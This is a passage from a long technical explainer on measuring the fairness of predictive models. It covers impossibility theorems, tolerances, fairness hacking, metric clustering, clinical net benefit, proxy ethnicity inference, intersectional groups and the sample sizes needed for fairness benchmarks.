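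Averages are enough to see why. If a score is calibrated within a group, its average there equals the base rate p. Let x be the average score of people with the outcome and y the average score of people without it. The other two conditions make x and y the same in both groups, so each group must satisfy:

p = p × x + (1 − p) × y, which means p × (1 − x) = (1 − p) × y

Two different values of p can both satisfy this only if x = 1 and y = 0. The score must then be 1 for everyone who has the outcome and 0 for everyone else.

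Neither exception helps much in practice. Perfect prediction is rare, and equal base rates guarantee only that some score meets the conditions, which might be a useless one that gives everyone the same number. The theorem also doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to human decision-makers too, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out.

Other combinations of fairness criteria also conflict. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) describes how each pair of the main criteria conflicts when base rates differ. If a score has the same distribution in both groups overall, and also among people with the same outcome, it has no predictive value. If a given score corresponds to the same probability of the outcome in both groups, error rates can be equal at every threshold only if the score predicts perfectly, and its distribution can never be the same in both groups. Researchers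 who studied educational and employment tests found similar conflicts in the 1960s and 1970s.

Smola and Smola prove that if the groups' data differ at all, a model can pass every criterion on a finite list and still violate another, even when base rates are equal. This is because each criterion compares the groups' data in only one respect, so a finite list leaves other respects unchecked. The violated criterion may be unimportant, since under the theorem any difference between the groups' data counts as potential unfairness, including differences that nobody would object to. Smola and Smola also show that, under standard assumptions, the worst violation that a well-chosen list can miss shrinks as the list grows, though it never reaches zero. An industry can therefore learn a lot from a short list of metrics, but it shouldn't certify a model as "fair" for passing them.

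### How accuracy affects the conflict

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, measure how much unfairness is left over when a model can't satisfy everything. Their result covers scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole. They add up two kinds of gap: differences in outcome between people with the same score, and differences in score between people with the same outcome. Each gap has a weight that depends on how many people it affects and how mixed the groups are at that point. For a yes-or-no outcome, the total is fixed:

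Weighted sum of gaps = mean-squared error × (group A's share of people with the outcome − its share of people without it)

The mean-squared error is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. The hospital model only gives flags, so the predicted probability is 68% for flagged patients and 12% for unflagged patients, the shares of all patients in each category who return. This gives an error of 0.150. Group A makes up 71% of the patients who return and 38% of those who don't, a difference of 0.33, so the total is 0.150 × 0.33, or about 0.050. All of it comes from the first kind of gap, because the error rates are equal.

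If the developer cuts group B's false alarms to 40, the mean-squared error falls to 0.118 and the total to 0.039. About 0.023 of that total still comes from the first kind of gap, and 0.016 now comes from the difference in false-positive rates. By this measure, the more accurate model is fairer overall, even though it fails a test the old model passed.

Elzayn and Goldin checked the identity on the COMPAS data and three other standard datasets. In the COMPAS experiments, models became more accurate as they used more of the features, and the total fell as predicted. They also tried methods from two popular fairness toolkits. Reducing one gap tended to increase another, and the total usually grew because accuracy fell. A benchmark that scored only the reduced gap would rate such a method as an improvement and miss any increase in other gaps or loss of accuracy.

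However, the total is seriously flawed as a headline score because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. A model could harm each group in a different way and still have a low total. The paper presents the identity as a description of what is possible and doesn't claim that such offsets are ethically acceptable.

The conflict can also disappear when the outcome is a quantity, such as a cost or a length of stay. Elzayn and Goldin describe a model that predicts a number between 0 and 1 from inputs that show only which half of the range the true number is in. It predicts 0.25 for everyone in the lower half and 0.75 for everyone in the upper half. One group makes up 10% of the people in the lower half and 90% of those in the upper half, but within each half the two groups have the same spread of outcomes. The model is calibrated for both groups, and people with the same outcome get the same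 prediction, even though the groups have different averages and the predictions are imperfect. The example is constructed, and Elzayn and Goldin also identify conditions under which the conflict returns.

### What small tolerances allow

The theorems are about exact equality, which few regulators or buyers would demand. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, asked what happens if rates may differ by a few points. For false-positive rates, false-negative rates and accuracy, they derived the share of all possible pairs of error rates that can satisfy the three tolerances at once:

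Share = 4γ/ε − 4γ²/ε²

Here γ is the tolerance and ε is the difference in base rates. With a tolerance of 5 points, the share is 1 when base rates differ by 10 points, so every pair of error rates can work, and 0.56 when they differ by 30 points.

Replacing accuracy with PPV makes the problem harder, so Bell and colleagues had to search a grid of possible values by computer. The number of workable combinations rose from 3,640 with zero tolerance to 199,314 with a 10-point tolerance. They found a 5-point tolerance was generally enough when base rates differed by up to 10 points, and sometimes enough when they differed by up to 20.

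In the hospital example, all three tolerances could be met if group B's base rate were 40% instead of 20%. Lowering group B's FPR from 0.20 to 0.17 would then bring its PPV to 0.76, within 5 points of group A's. At the actual base rate of 20%, even the most favourable values the tolerances allow, a TPR of 0.85 and an FPR of 0.15, would give group B a PPV of only 0.59, 21 points below group A's. The hospital would need a much more accurate model to meet all three tolerances.

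This is consistent with a second theorem, in which Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can approximately meet their three conditions only if the data are close to one of the two exceptions. The leeway therefore vanishes as the tolerance goes to zero. Bell and colleagues measured how much leeway there is at tolerances people might accept.

They then looked for solutions in real data on exams, student performance, loans, diabetes and US census topics. In 29 of 32 combinations of outcome and sensitive attribute, they could select some number of people so that all three rates were nearly equal across groups. The failures included a German-language exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones.

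The 29 successes are weaker evidence than they seem because the search used the true outcomes to pick people. It proved that a suitable selection existed, but not that anyone could train a model to find it. Some solutions also selected very few people. In the diabetes data, where base rates differed by 45 points between the sexes, the method worked only when it selected 5% to 10% of patients. At that level most error rates are close to zero or to one another, and a gap of a few points between groups can still be a large ratio. The form of the tolerance therefore matters, and *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) derives further impossibility results for the ratio between two groups' risks. Bell and colleagues add that testing intersectional groups, such as Black women, tends to widen the differences in base rates and leave fewer solutions.

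Other researchers avoid the conflict by changing the problem. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) summarises an earlier approach that requires the score to be calibrated and the resulting decisions to have equal error rates, which works under certain conditions. The paper also models people who can change their behaviour in response to the decision rule, and proves that rules with equal error rates and equal PPVs can then exist. A benchmark can't easily test for this, because its dataset records how people behaved under an older rule.

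A calibrated score can still produce unequal positive predictive values (PPVs) across groups once a hospital applies a threshold. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) gives a method for making decisions that equalise PPVs, although error rates can still differ. If the scores are slightly miscalibrated, the PPV gap is at most twice the largest calibration error, so scores that are off by up to 3 percentage points give a gap of no more than 6.

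### Reporting every metric and requiring parity

A benchmark can still report every metric despite these results. ProPublica's tables listed error rates and predictive values side by side, which was possible because both are calculated from the same four counts. An industry generally can't require parity on all of them, though. A consensus metric set that lists equalised odds, predictive parity and statistical parity is reasonable as a reporting format, but almost every useful model would fail if it had to satisfy all three.

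Full reporting requires only each group's base rate, TPR and PPV, from which a reader can work out its FPR, selection rate and accuracy. The base rate is essential because an error in it distorts some metrics more than others. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a data-processing mistake had left too many reoffenders in ProPublica's dataset, raising the overall recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake affected the predictive values but had little effect on the error rates, which ProPublica's argument relied on. A vendor's PPV on a benchmark could likewise improve if the test data contained an unusually large share of people with the outcome.

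A buyer who sees every metric must still decide which gap matters. Huang, Nourian and Griest (2021), writing from the credit-scoring company FICO, describe this problem in *Hidden Technical Debts for Fair Machine Learning in Financial Services*. Because the metrics conflict, a lender has to justify its choice to regulators and auditors, and changing the metric after a system is in use is expensive. They suggest treating fairness as a tolerance to weigh against other goals rather than as a strict constraint, but acknowledge that someone then has to decide "how fair is fair enough?" If the industry agreed on a metric, each lender would at least not have to defend its choice alone.

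### Preserving existing patterns or changing them

People who choose different metrics often disagree about whether the differences between groups in the data are acceptable. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell) divides metrics into bias-preserving and bias-transforming ones. Equalised odds is bias-preserving because it takes recorded outcomes as the standard, so a model that reproduces them perfectly passes. Statistical parity is bias-transforming because the same model fails whenever base rates differ between groups, and somebody has to decide whether the difference is justified.

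Wachter and colleagues connect this to the legal ideas of formal and substantive equality, which roughly match equality and equity. They argue that EU non-discrimination law aims at substantive equality, so bias-preserving metrics, the more common kind, fit its purpose poorly.

Whether a hospital should accept a difference in base rates between groups depends on its cause. Group B's patients may return less often because they are healthier, or because they live far away or can't afford another stay. The benchmark's data would look the same in both cases. If group B is healthier, equal selection rates would send nurses to people who don't need them while sicker patients in group A go without. But if distance or money keeps group B's patients away, a perfectly accurate model would give them less help because those patients already get less care.

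The appropriate metric can also vary by industry. Chouldechova considers statistical parity well suited to employment and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

### Parity or a minimum standard

Another problem with parity metrics is that a developer can close a gap by making the better-off group worse off. In the hospital example, wrongly flagging another 300 people in group A would lower its PPV to group B's 0.50. The gap would be zero, but nurses would waste time on 400 false alarms instead of 100, and nobody in group B would be better off.

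*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that many current fairness measures encourage "levelling down", which means making performance more equal by making some groups worse off. If a metric measures only how performance is distributed between groups, developers can respond only by redistributing it. The paper objects that levelling down works against the field's presumed aim of improving outcomes for disadvantaged groups, and that researchers rarely collect the evidence needed to justify making anyone worse off. It proposes focusing on harms instead.

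Developers can instead require a minimum level of performance for every group. Matos and colleagues report that some researchers prefer this because performance naturally varies between groups. Levelling down does not help meet such a rule, since making group A worse does not bring group B closer to the minimum. Minimum standards also avoid the direct conflict between parity metrics. The hospital model would pass a rule requiring a TPR of at least 0.80, an FPR of at most 0.20 and a PPV of at least 0.50 in both groups, although it fails predictive parity.

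The numbers must still be compatible. If the industry raised the minimum PPV to 0.80, the identity would require group B's FPR to be no higher than 0.05 at a TPR of 0.80. A better model might achieve that, but no model could satisfy all the parity requirements without eliminating false alarms.

A minimum also does not limit the gap between groups that meet it. A model with a PPV of 0.95 for group A and 0.50 for group B would pass. That gap may be acceptable when the hospital has enough nurses for everyone it flags. It is harder to defend when the groups compete for a limited number of loans or jobs, because an advantage for one group then directly disadvantages the other.

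## Cutting dozens of metrics to a short list

When fairness metrics conflict, a developer who chooses one after seeing the results can usually find one that the model passes. Putman, Lewis and Rudoler, in *How is fairness measured in practice?*, use the term "fairness washing" for reporting only the measures on which an algorithm does well, which makes it appear to have met a rigorous standard. Developers can't choose metrics this way if their industry fixes the list before anyone runs a test.

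Researchers currently have plenty of freedom to choose their metrics. Putman and colleagues surveyed 312 articles on the fairness of predictive algorithms and counted 144 mathematically distinct metrics. The median article used three. Three-quarters of the articles justified their metrics by citing earlier use, and only 4.8% gave evidence that the metrics were valid for their particular case. A reader would have no way to tell whether an author had picked a flattering metric, though the survey doesn't prove that any did.

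### How far free choice can move a verdict

Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, trained a model on US medical survey data to predict how much health care people would use, then computed 12 fairness metrics. For race, four metrics pointed to bias against White people and eight to bias against Black people. For marital status, two pointed to bias against widowed people and ten to bias against everyone else. A dishonest engineer could therefore argue either side by quoting one number. (All 12 metrics fell on one side or the other, so the count seems to go by the direction of each gap and not its size.)

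An engineer can also keep the same metric and choose the group that gives the desired result. The survey data contained 134 yes-or-no attributes. If someone tests all of them at the usual 5% significance level, about seven will show a bias by chance. The standard correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. In this model, the racial gap in true-positive rates was 12.1 percentage points, which was barely significant before the correction and not significant after it. But a company that wants to find no bias could exploit the correction by testing many irrelevant attributes, since each one makes a real gap harder to confirm. The list of groups therefore also needs to be fixed in advance. Meding and Hagendorff recommend pre-registration, in which researchers publish their metrics and methods before they collect the data.

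Even with a single metric, a model's score can depend heavily on how the evaluation is set up. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) tested models that predicted who had public health insurance, using the equalised odds difference, which runs from 0 (no gap) to 1. It evaluated each model in 28 ways by varying three choices: whether to compare White people with everyone else combined or take the largest gap between any two racial groups, whether to keep or exclude small groups, and which of seven test samples to use, such as the full data or Los Angeles only. For 94.51% of the 61,440 models, the score varied by at least 0.9 across these evaluations. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 in the main evaluation and 0 in the most favourable one.

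Much of that spread probably comes from tiny groups. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data, and one person can greatly change the error rate of a group with only a few members. The result still matters for a benchmark because a developer could exploit the noise. So a consensus metric set also has to specify which groups to compare and which test sample to use.

### Removing duplicates

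One way to shorten a list is to drop metrics that measure the same thing. Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Enough*, tried this with 30 metrics from AI Fairness 360, an IBM toolkit. Of these, 26 apply to a model's decisions and 4 to the dataset.

They trained models on seven public datasets, including COMPAS, German credit records and the passengers of the Titanic. For each dataset they built a standard model and two versions that used methods for reducing bias, and they repeated the process on 25 different splits of the data. They then calculated how closely each pair of metrics rose and fell together across the runs, using a rank correlation, and turned it into a distance:

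Distance = 1 − |correlation|

A clustering algorithm merged the closest metrics first, until the remaining clusters were more than 0.57 apart. Any cut-off between 0.49 and 0.64 would have given the same clusters. The four dataset metrics formed three clusters and the other 26 formed seven.

| Cluster | Number of metrics | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Group error and selection rates | 8 | Gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates, statistical parity |
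| Missed cases and overall errors | 4 | Gap in the share of unflagged people who had the outcome, gap in error rates |
| False discoveries | 2 | Gap in the share of flags that were wrong (1 − PPV) |
| Absolute odds and bias amplification | 2 | Average absolute gap in true-positive and false-positive rates |
| Inequality between individuals | 3 | Theil index, a measure borrowed from income inequality |
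| Inequality between groups | 6 | Theil index between groups |
| Selection rate | 1 | Share of everyone selected |

Majumder and colleagues advise developers to decide which kind of fairness they want, find the matching clusters and test one metric from each. They would ignore the two inequality clusters, whose values hardly changed with the data. The selection-rate cluster could go too. It contains the share of all people selected, which doesn't compare groups, and the study set the ideal value of that share at zero, so all seven datasets counted as unfair by that measure. That leaves four clusters. Predictive parity and the error-rate gaps are in different ones, as one would expect from the impossibility results.

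The largest cluster is harder to accept because it groups statistical parity with equal opportunity, so a developer who followed the advice could report either. The hospital model from earlier sections satisfies equal opportunity, with identical true-positive rates in both groups, but fails statistical parity because its selection rates are 18 percentage points apart. Two metrics can move together from run to run and still give different results on whether a given model is fair. In the study's own results on the census income data, the gap in false-positive rates counted as fair, while the gap in true-positive rates and the statistical parity gap counted as unfair. Majumder and colleagues acknowledge that choosing one metric is risky when those in a cluster give conflicting results, and suggest using one that rates the model as fair and one that rates it as unfair.

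The distance formula also ignores the sign of the correlation, so it treats two metrics that reliably move in opposite directions as near-duplicates. This is harmless for true-positive and false-negative rates, which always add up to 1. It would be a serious mistake for two metrics that trade off against each other, because a buyer most needs to see both. *One Table, Many Queries* (2026), a benchmark for models that work with tables of data, avoids this by pooling metrics only if they estimate the same quantity and by keeping both ends of a trade-off. It examined quality metrics for generated data, not fairness metrics, and could remove only nine of 29. Four of those nine were the same quantity written differently.

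Newer fairness research also suggests that clusters of metrics found in one setting don't reliably hold in another. *Fairness-aware Multiobjective Evolutionary Learning* (2024) tracked 25 fairness measures and found that the correlations between them changed as a model trained. Its method therefore repeatedly reselects a representative subset, which suits a developer but not a benchmark that has to keep its list stable. For language models, *Why Don't Prompt-Based Fairness Metrics Correlate?* (2024) had to search for combinations of prompts that would make the metrics correlate. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes checking whether two measures rank systems in the same order, which is closer to what a benchmark needs.

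Majumder and colleagues tested their clusters only with logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and only one of their datasets was medical. An industry would have to repeat the analysis on its own data before relying on the clusters.

A benchmark can shorten its list more safely by publishing the four counts in each group's confusion matrix, because at least 16 of the 26 metrics can be calculated from those counts on any dataset. Readers can then compute these metrics themselves, so a developer gains nothing by leaving one out of a press release. Majumder and colleagues warn against grouping metrics by their formulas, because formulas that look different can behave alike. The warning is fair when judging which metrics are similar, but it doesn't affect metrics that can be calculated exactly from the same counts.

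### Screening for quality

Because a unique metric can still be a bad one, Matos and colleagues sorted the 63 clinical metrics in their review into three categories: recommended under a condition, use with caution, and inadvisable. Only three metrics were conditionally recommended.

| Metric | Verdict | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC parity | Recommended | If paired with a calibration metric, since it only measures ranking |
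| Conditional statistical parity | Recommended | If the legitimate factor and the sensitive attribute are not expected to interact |
| Subgroup net benefit | Recommended | If there is a clear rationale in terms of clinical usefulness |
| Calibration gaps | Caution | Need a calibration plot for each group and a ranking metric |
| Gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates | Caution | Informative together, but the threshold is often arbitrary |
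| Predictive parity | Caution | Needs the matching figure for unflagged patients |
| Statistical parity | Caution | Useful only if groups do not differ in risk |
| Equalised odds | Inadvisable | Unclear how to combine two error rates |
| Accuracy gap | Inadvisable | Treats all errors alike, and a flawed model can beat a sound one |

In the hospital example, suppose conditional statistical parity uses an admission in the past year as the legitimate factor. Equal selection rates among recently admitted patients make sense if those patients face the same risk in both groups. If the risk is much higher in group A, perhaps because group B's admissions were mostly for minor problems, equal rates would hide a real difference.

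The same example shows why the accuracy gap fails. The hospital model is right about 80% of group B, but a model that flagged nobody would be too, because 80% of the group don't return. The two models have the same accuracy, even though the hospital model finds 160 of the 200 returning patients and the other finds none.

Many researchers would dispute the verdict on equalised odds, which Matos and colleagues themselves describe as widely used. Matos and colleagues object mainly to reducing it to one number. Suppose group B's true-positive rate is 10 points lower than group A's and its false-positive rate is 10 points higher, so the model serves group B worse in both respects. The average odds difference in IBM's toolkit averages the two signed gaps, which gives zero. The toolkit's absolute version gives 10 points.

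However, equalised odds as Hardt and colleagues defined it requires both gaps to be zero, which can be checked without averaging them. Reporting the two gaps side by side would probably satisfy both sides. Matos and colleagues also object that equalised odds and predictive parity are incompatible when base rates differ. This is true, but it is equally an objection to predictive parity, which they rate more favourably.

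They also apply their standard of evidence unevenly. They call several metrics inadvisable because nobody has tested them enough in health care, yet they recommend subgroup net benefit, which comes from a single preprint and which they say needs further empirical evaluation. They would probably argue that a clinical model exists to improve patients' outcomes, and that no other metric in the review was designed to measure usefulness. But the condition on their recommendation has already changed. An earlier version of the review, *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2025), recommended the metric only if the benefit lay in true negatives, meaning patients whom the model correctly does not flag.

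Wachter and colleagues' argument about EU law suggests a deeper objection. Two of the three recommended metrics, AUROC parity and subgroup net benefit, take recorded outcomes as the standard, so they would preserve any unfairness in the records. Someone who distrusts the recorded outcomes would give more weight to statistical parity when groups differ in recorded risk, which is where Matos and colleagues urge caution.

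The reviewers based their verdicts on their reading of the literature, not on simulations or patient data, so the verdicts are best treated as informed expert opinion. Matos and colleagues call for both kinds of evidence. Practice would change a lot if developers followed the verdicts. In Putman and colleagues' survey, confusion-matrix metrics accounted for about 80% of all uses. Only one of the three recommended metrics, conditional statistical parity, resembles the usual choices.

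### What net benefit adds

Net benefit can reverse the impression that other metrics give. It credits a model for correct flags and deducts a penalty for false alarms, weighted by w, which depends on the decision threshold. If a hospital acts whenever a patient's risk of return is at least 20%, w is 0.25, which implies that the hospital is willing to accept four false alarms for each correct flag.

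At that threshold, the hospital model's net benefit is 0.375 in group A and 0.12 in group B, so group A seems to gain three times as much.

The hospital could instead offer extra help to everyone without using a model. The true-positive and false-positive rates would then both be 1, and the net benefit would be base rate − (1 − base rate) × w, which is 0.375 in group A and 0 in group B. The model does no better than this in group A but adds 0.12 in group B. It therefore adds value only in the group with the lower selection rate, which a statistical parity check would have flagged as disadvantaged.

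The result depends heavily on the weight given to false alarms. The table below changes only that weight and keeps the model's flags the same. The gain is the model's net benefit minus that of flagging everyone or flagging nobody, whichever is higher. Flagging nobody always scores 0.

| Threshold | Weight w | Model, A | Flag everyone, A | Gain in A | Model, B | Flag everyone, B | Gain in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
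| 20% | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 33% | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.20 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.60 | 0 |

At a threshold of 20% only group B gains, at 50% only group A gains, and in between both gain. A vendor who could choose the threshold after the test could therefore choose which group the model appears to help. With a real risk score, the flags would change with the threshold, so the figures would differ.

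Researchers can tie the threshold to clinical practice instead. In the diabetes study that introduced subgroup net benefit, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues took a 15% threshold from a risk score that doctors already use, as Matos and colleagues report. The study also included a treatment weight of 0.58, the proportion by which a prevention programme had reduced diabetes risk. This weight brings the metric closer to health outcomes, but using it means assuming that the programme works equally well for every ethnic group.

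### A core set for clinical prediction

The earlier version of the review ends with recommendations that are close to a short list. Matos and colleagues give priority to ranking, calibration and clinical usefulness, and want plots for each group as well as summary numbers. They recommend using error rates only in pairs and only where doctors have an established threshold, and using metrics that don't need labels when the labels are in doubt. Combining these recommendations with the lessons about redundancy gives a core set of five items, each reported for every group with a confidence interval where one applies.

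| Item | What it contributes | What people still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The four confusion-matrix counts at a stated threshold | Lets readers compute error rates, selection rates and predictive values | Which threshold, and which errors matter most |
| AUROC | Measures ranking without a threshold | How large a gap is clinically important |
| Calibration plot | Shows whether scores overstate or understate risk | How much error is tolerable near treatment thresholds |
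| Net benefit, next to flagging everyone and flagging nobody | Shows whether using the model helps the group | How many false alarms one correct flag is worth |
| Selection rates among patients with similar health needs | Gives a check that does not rely on the outcome label | Which differences in need are legitimate |

This set is enough to calculate AUROC parity, conditional statistical parity and subgroup net benefit. It omits combined scores such as equalised odds, but readers can calculate those from the counts. The last item is the easiest to manipulate, because a developer could choose a measure of need that makes a gap look justified. The industry would have to name the measure in advance, and should avoid measures that depend on past access to care, such as health spending.

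A short list standardises which metrics developers report, but it doesn't set acceptable values for them. Matos and colleagues favour a minimum acceptable performance for every group over strict parity, but don't say what the minimum should be. The metrics that matter most may also differ between sensitive attributes. In *I think this is fair* (2025), participants assessed a credit model and chose fairness metrics for it. Only six used the same metric or combination of metrics for every characteristic they examined. For foreign-worker status, the most popular choice was equalised odds, which the clinical reviewers advise against.

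The threshold is the one judgement that a benchmark can partly leave to its users. Hospitals differ in how many nurses they have, so no single threshold will suit them all. A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of thresholds, so if a benchmark reported one for each group, a hospital could look up the results at its own threshold. For the hospital in the example, the curves would show that group A gains nothing from the model unless false alarms are given enough weight to rule out helping everyone.

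## Defining groups and testing enough people in each

Two benchmarks can apply the same formula to the same model and report different gaps if they group people differently. Suppose a readmission model finds 80% of the White patients who will return, 85% of the Asian patients and 70% of the Black patients, and that equal numbers of Asian and Black patients return. A benchmark that compares White patients with everyone else reports true-positive rates of 80% and 77.5%, a gap of 2.5 percentage points. A benchmark that keeps the three groups separate reports a largest gap of 15 points.

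Fairness researchers have not settled on one set of categories. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) cites a review of 60 fairness papers that found 14 schemes for classifying race, none of which matched US Census standards.

### Categories and labels

The categories that matter vary by country. Mahamadou and colleagues give examples that US frameworks don't cover: caste in South Asia, and language and the rural-urban divide in Africa. An international benchmark could require a few common groups, such as age bands and sex, and let each country add its own. Its results would then be comparable across countries only for the common groups.

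Benchmarks also need to state where the group labels came from. A patient may report their own ethnicity, a receptionist may guess it, or software may infer it, and these labels can differ for the same person. For some tools, a physical measurement is more relevant than ethnicity. Skin tone, for example, affects models that examine photographs of skin, and it varies widely within ethnic groups. Testers then have to agree on a scale. The Fitzpatrick scale has six skin types, based on how skin reacts to sunlight, while the Monk scale has ten shades, so "the darkest group" covers different people on each.

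Often the data has no group labels. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of medical AI devices approved in the US, in which fewer than 4% provided information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 1% on socioeconomic factors. In lending, US law generally bars creditors from collecting data on an applicant's race, except for mortgages.

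### Inferring ethnicity from surname and address

When ethnicity is missing, US regulators and companies often estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The method combines census data on surnames with data on where each group lives:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

Suppose there are only two groups, and 70% of people with a certain surname are White and 30% are Black. Suppose also that one in 1,000 of all White people and three in 1,000 of all Black people live in a given area. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by its rate of living in the area gives 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for White people and 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 for Black people, in units of one per 1,000. A resident of the area with that surname therefore has a 0.9 / (0.7 + 0.9) = 56% chance of being Black.

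An analyst can then label the person Black, or count them as 56% Black and 44% White. According to *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023), both approaches assume that race is unrelated to the outcome among people who share a surname, an area and other recorded characteristics. The assumption fails if Black patients get worse care than White neighbours with the same surname, which is the kind of disparity a tester is looking for.

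Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, checked a version that also uses first names against the self-reported race of 1.85 million voters in North Carolina. The method labelled 81% of voters correctly overall, including 91% of White voters but only 65% of Black voters. It labelled most of the misclassified Black voters as White.

Xin and colleagues then linked the voters to average car insurance premiums for their postcode, age and sex. The table shows how much more each group paid per month than White voters.

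| Group | Self-reported race | Expected from mislabelling alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Other | $2.53 | $1.33 | $2.93 |

The gap for Black voters grew by 29% when the researchers used inferred race, even though mislabelling on its own shrinks every gap, because White voters misplaced in other groups pull those groups' averages towards the White average. The gap probably grew because the errors depend on where people live. The method tends to assign people to the group that predominates locally, so it counts some Black residents of cheaper, mostly White areas as White, and some White residents of more expensive, mostly Black areas as Black. The effect may be unusually strong here because premiums in this dataset varied only by postcode, age and sex. A tester with only the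 inferred labels could not know whether the true gap was larger or smaller.

The errors also vary with age. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), which concerns LinkedIn members, mentions reports that BISG works less well for younger people. A benchmark for graduate hiring could therefore have worse labels than one for elderly care. Statistical corrections exist, but they add their own assumptions. Benchmark developers who have to use inferred ethnicity should disclose this and ask a sample of people to report their own ethnicity so that testers can estimate the error.

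### Intersectional groups

Even with perfect labels, checking one attribute at a time can miss serious gaps. Suppose a model's true-positive rate is 0.90 for White men and Black women but 0.70 for White women and Black men, and that all four groups are the same size. The rate is then 0.80 for men, women, Black people and White people, so a benchmark that reports race and sex separately shows no gap. Researchers call groups defined by a combination of attributes intersectional.

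Combining attributes multiplies the number of groups. Six ethnic groups, two sexes and four age bands make 48 groups, and adding yes-or-no disability status makes 96. If a test set of 5,000 patients were spread evenly over the 48 groups, each would have about 104 patients. If 20% of patients return, only about 21 in each group would do so.

Real data are much less even. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) divides a test sample of 5,000 US diabetes patients into 32 groups by race, sex and age. The sample had 2,689 women. Of these, 620 were in the oldest age band, and only 6 of those 620 were Hispanic. Eight of the 32 groups had fewer than 10 people. Testers commonly leave such groups out or merge them into "other", so nobody checks how the model performs for them.

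### How many people a test needs

The precision of a true-positive rate depends on the number of people who have the outcome, not on the size of the whole group. For a rate p measured on n positive cases, the usual 95% interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √[p × (1 − p) / n]

A rate of 0.80 measured on 50 positive cases has an interval of about ±0.11, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.69 to 0.91. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many cases.

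Comparing two groups takes even more data because both rates are uncertain. The table shows how many people a benchmark needs for an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% significance level. The calculations use a true rate of 0.80 for one group, a lower true rate for the other, and a base rate of 20%.

| True gap | Positive cases per group | People per group | People for 48 equal cells |
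|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 290 | 1,450 | 70,000 |
| 5 points | 1,090 | 5,450 | 262,000 |
| 2 points | 6,510 | 32,500 | 1.6 million |

Few test sets include enough people in each group. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* covered 45,602 women, but 25 of its 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 positive cases. At best, those subgroups were just large enough to detect a 10-point gap.

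Small groups also make pass marks hard to interpret. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested whether the AI's sensitivity was at most 5 points below that of the first human reader. Among women from the most deprived areas, the AI's measured sensitivity was 7 points higher, but it failed the test because the group had so few cancers that the interval ran from 10 points lower to 24 points higher.

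The usual formula fails in very small groups. If a model finds all five positive cases in a group, the formula gives an interval of 1.00 ± 0, as if the rate were certain. An exact calculation gives a range from 0.48 to 1.00. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, fails in the same way because every resample contains only successes. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that bootstrap intervals are unreliable for extremely small samples and proposes tests that adapt to group size.

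Matos and colleagues found that fairness metrics in medicine rarely came with confidence intervals and that sample size requirements were largely unaddressed. If a benchmark assumes that a model is fair until a test finds a significant gap, a vendor can pass more easily by testing fewer people. Requiring the vendor to show that any gap is below a limit gives it a reason to collect more data. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) builds metrics from hypothesis tests to encourage data collection, and reports experiments in which they did so.

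More data can't correct for differences in who enters the dataset. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* examined a model that predicted long-term opioid use after surgery. The model seemed to work much better for Black patients, who made up less than 5% of the sample, than for White patients. The difference shrank when the researchers compared patients with similar characteristics. A benchmark should therefore describe the patients in each group as well as count them.

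### Why the largest gap exaggerates

Benchmarks with many groups often report only the gap between the best and worst. On average, this overstates the true gap, because chance has usually raised the highest measured rate and lowered the lowest. Suppose a model's true rate is 0.80 in every group, and each group has 50 positive cases. With two groups, the measured gap averages about 6 points. With 48 groups, the gap between the highest and lowest averages about 25 points.

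*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) used simulations to test six ways of summarising differences between groups, including the largest gap, and found that all six exaggerated the differences. A model can therefore appear more biased by language than by age simply because there are more languages than age bands.

They recommend a summary that subtracts the expected noise:

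Corrected variance = variance of the measured rates − average sampling variance of those rates

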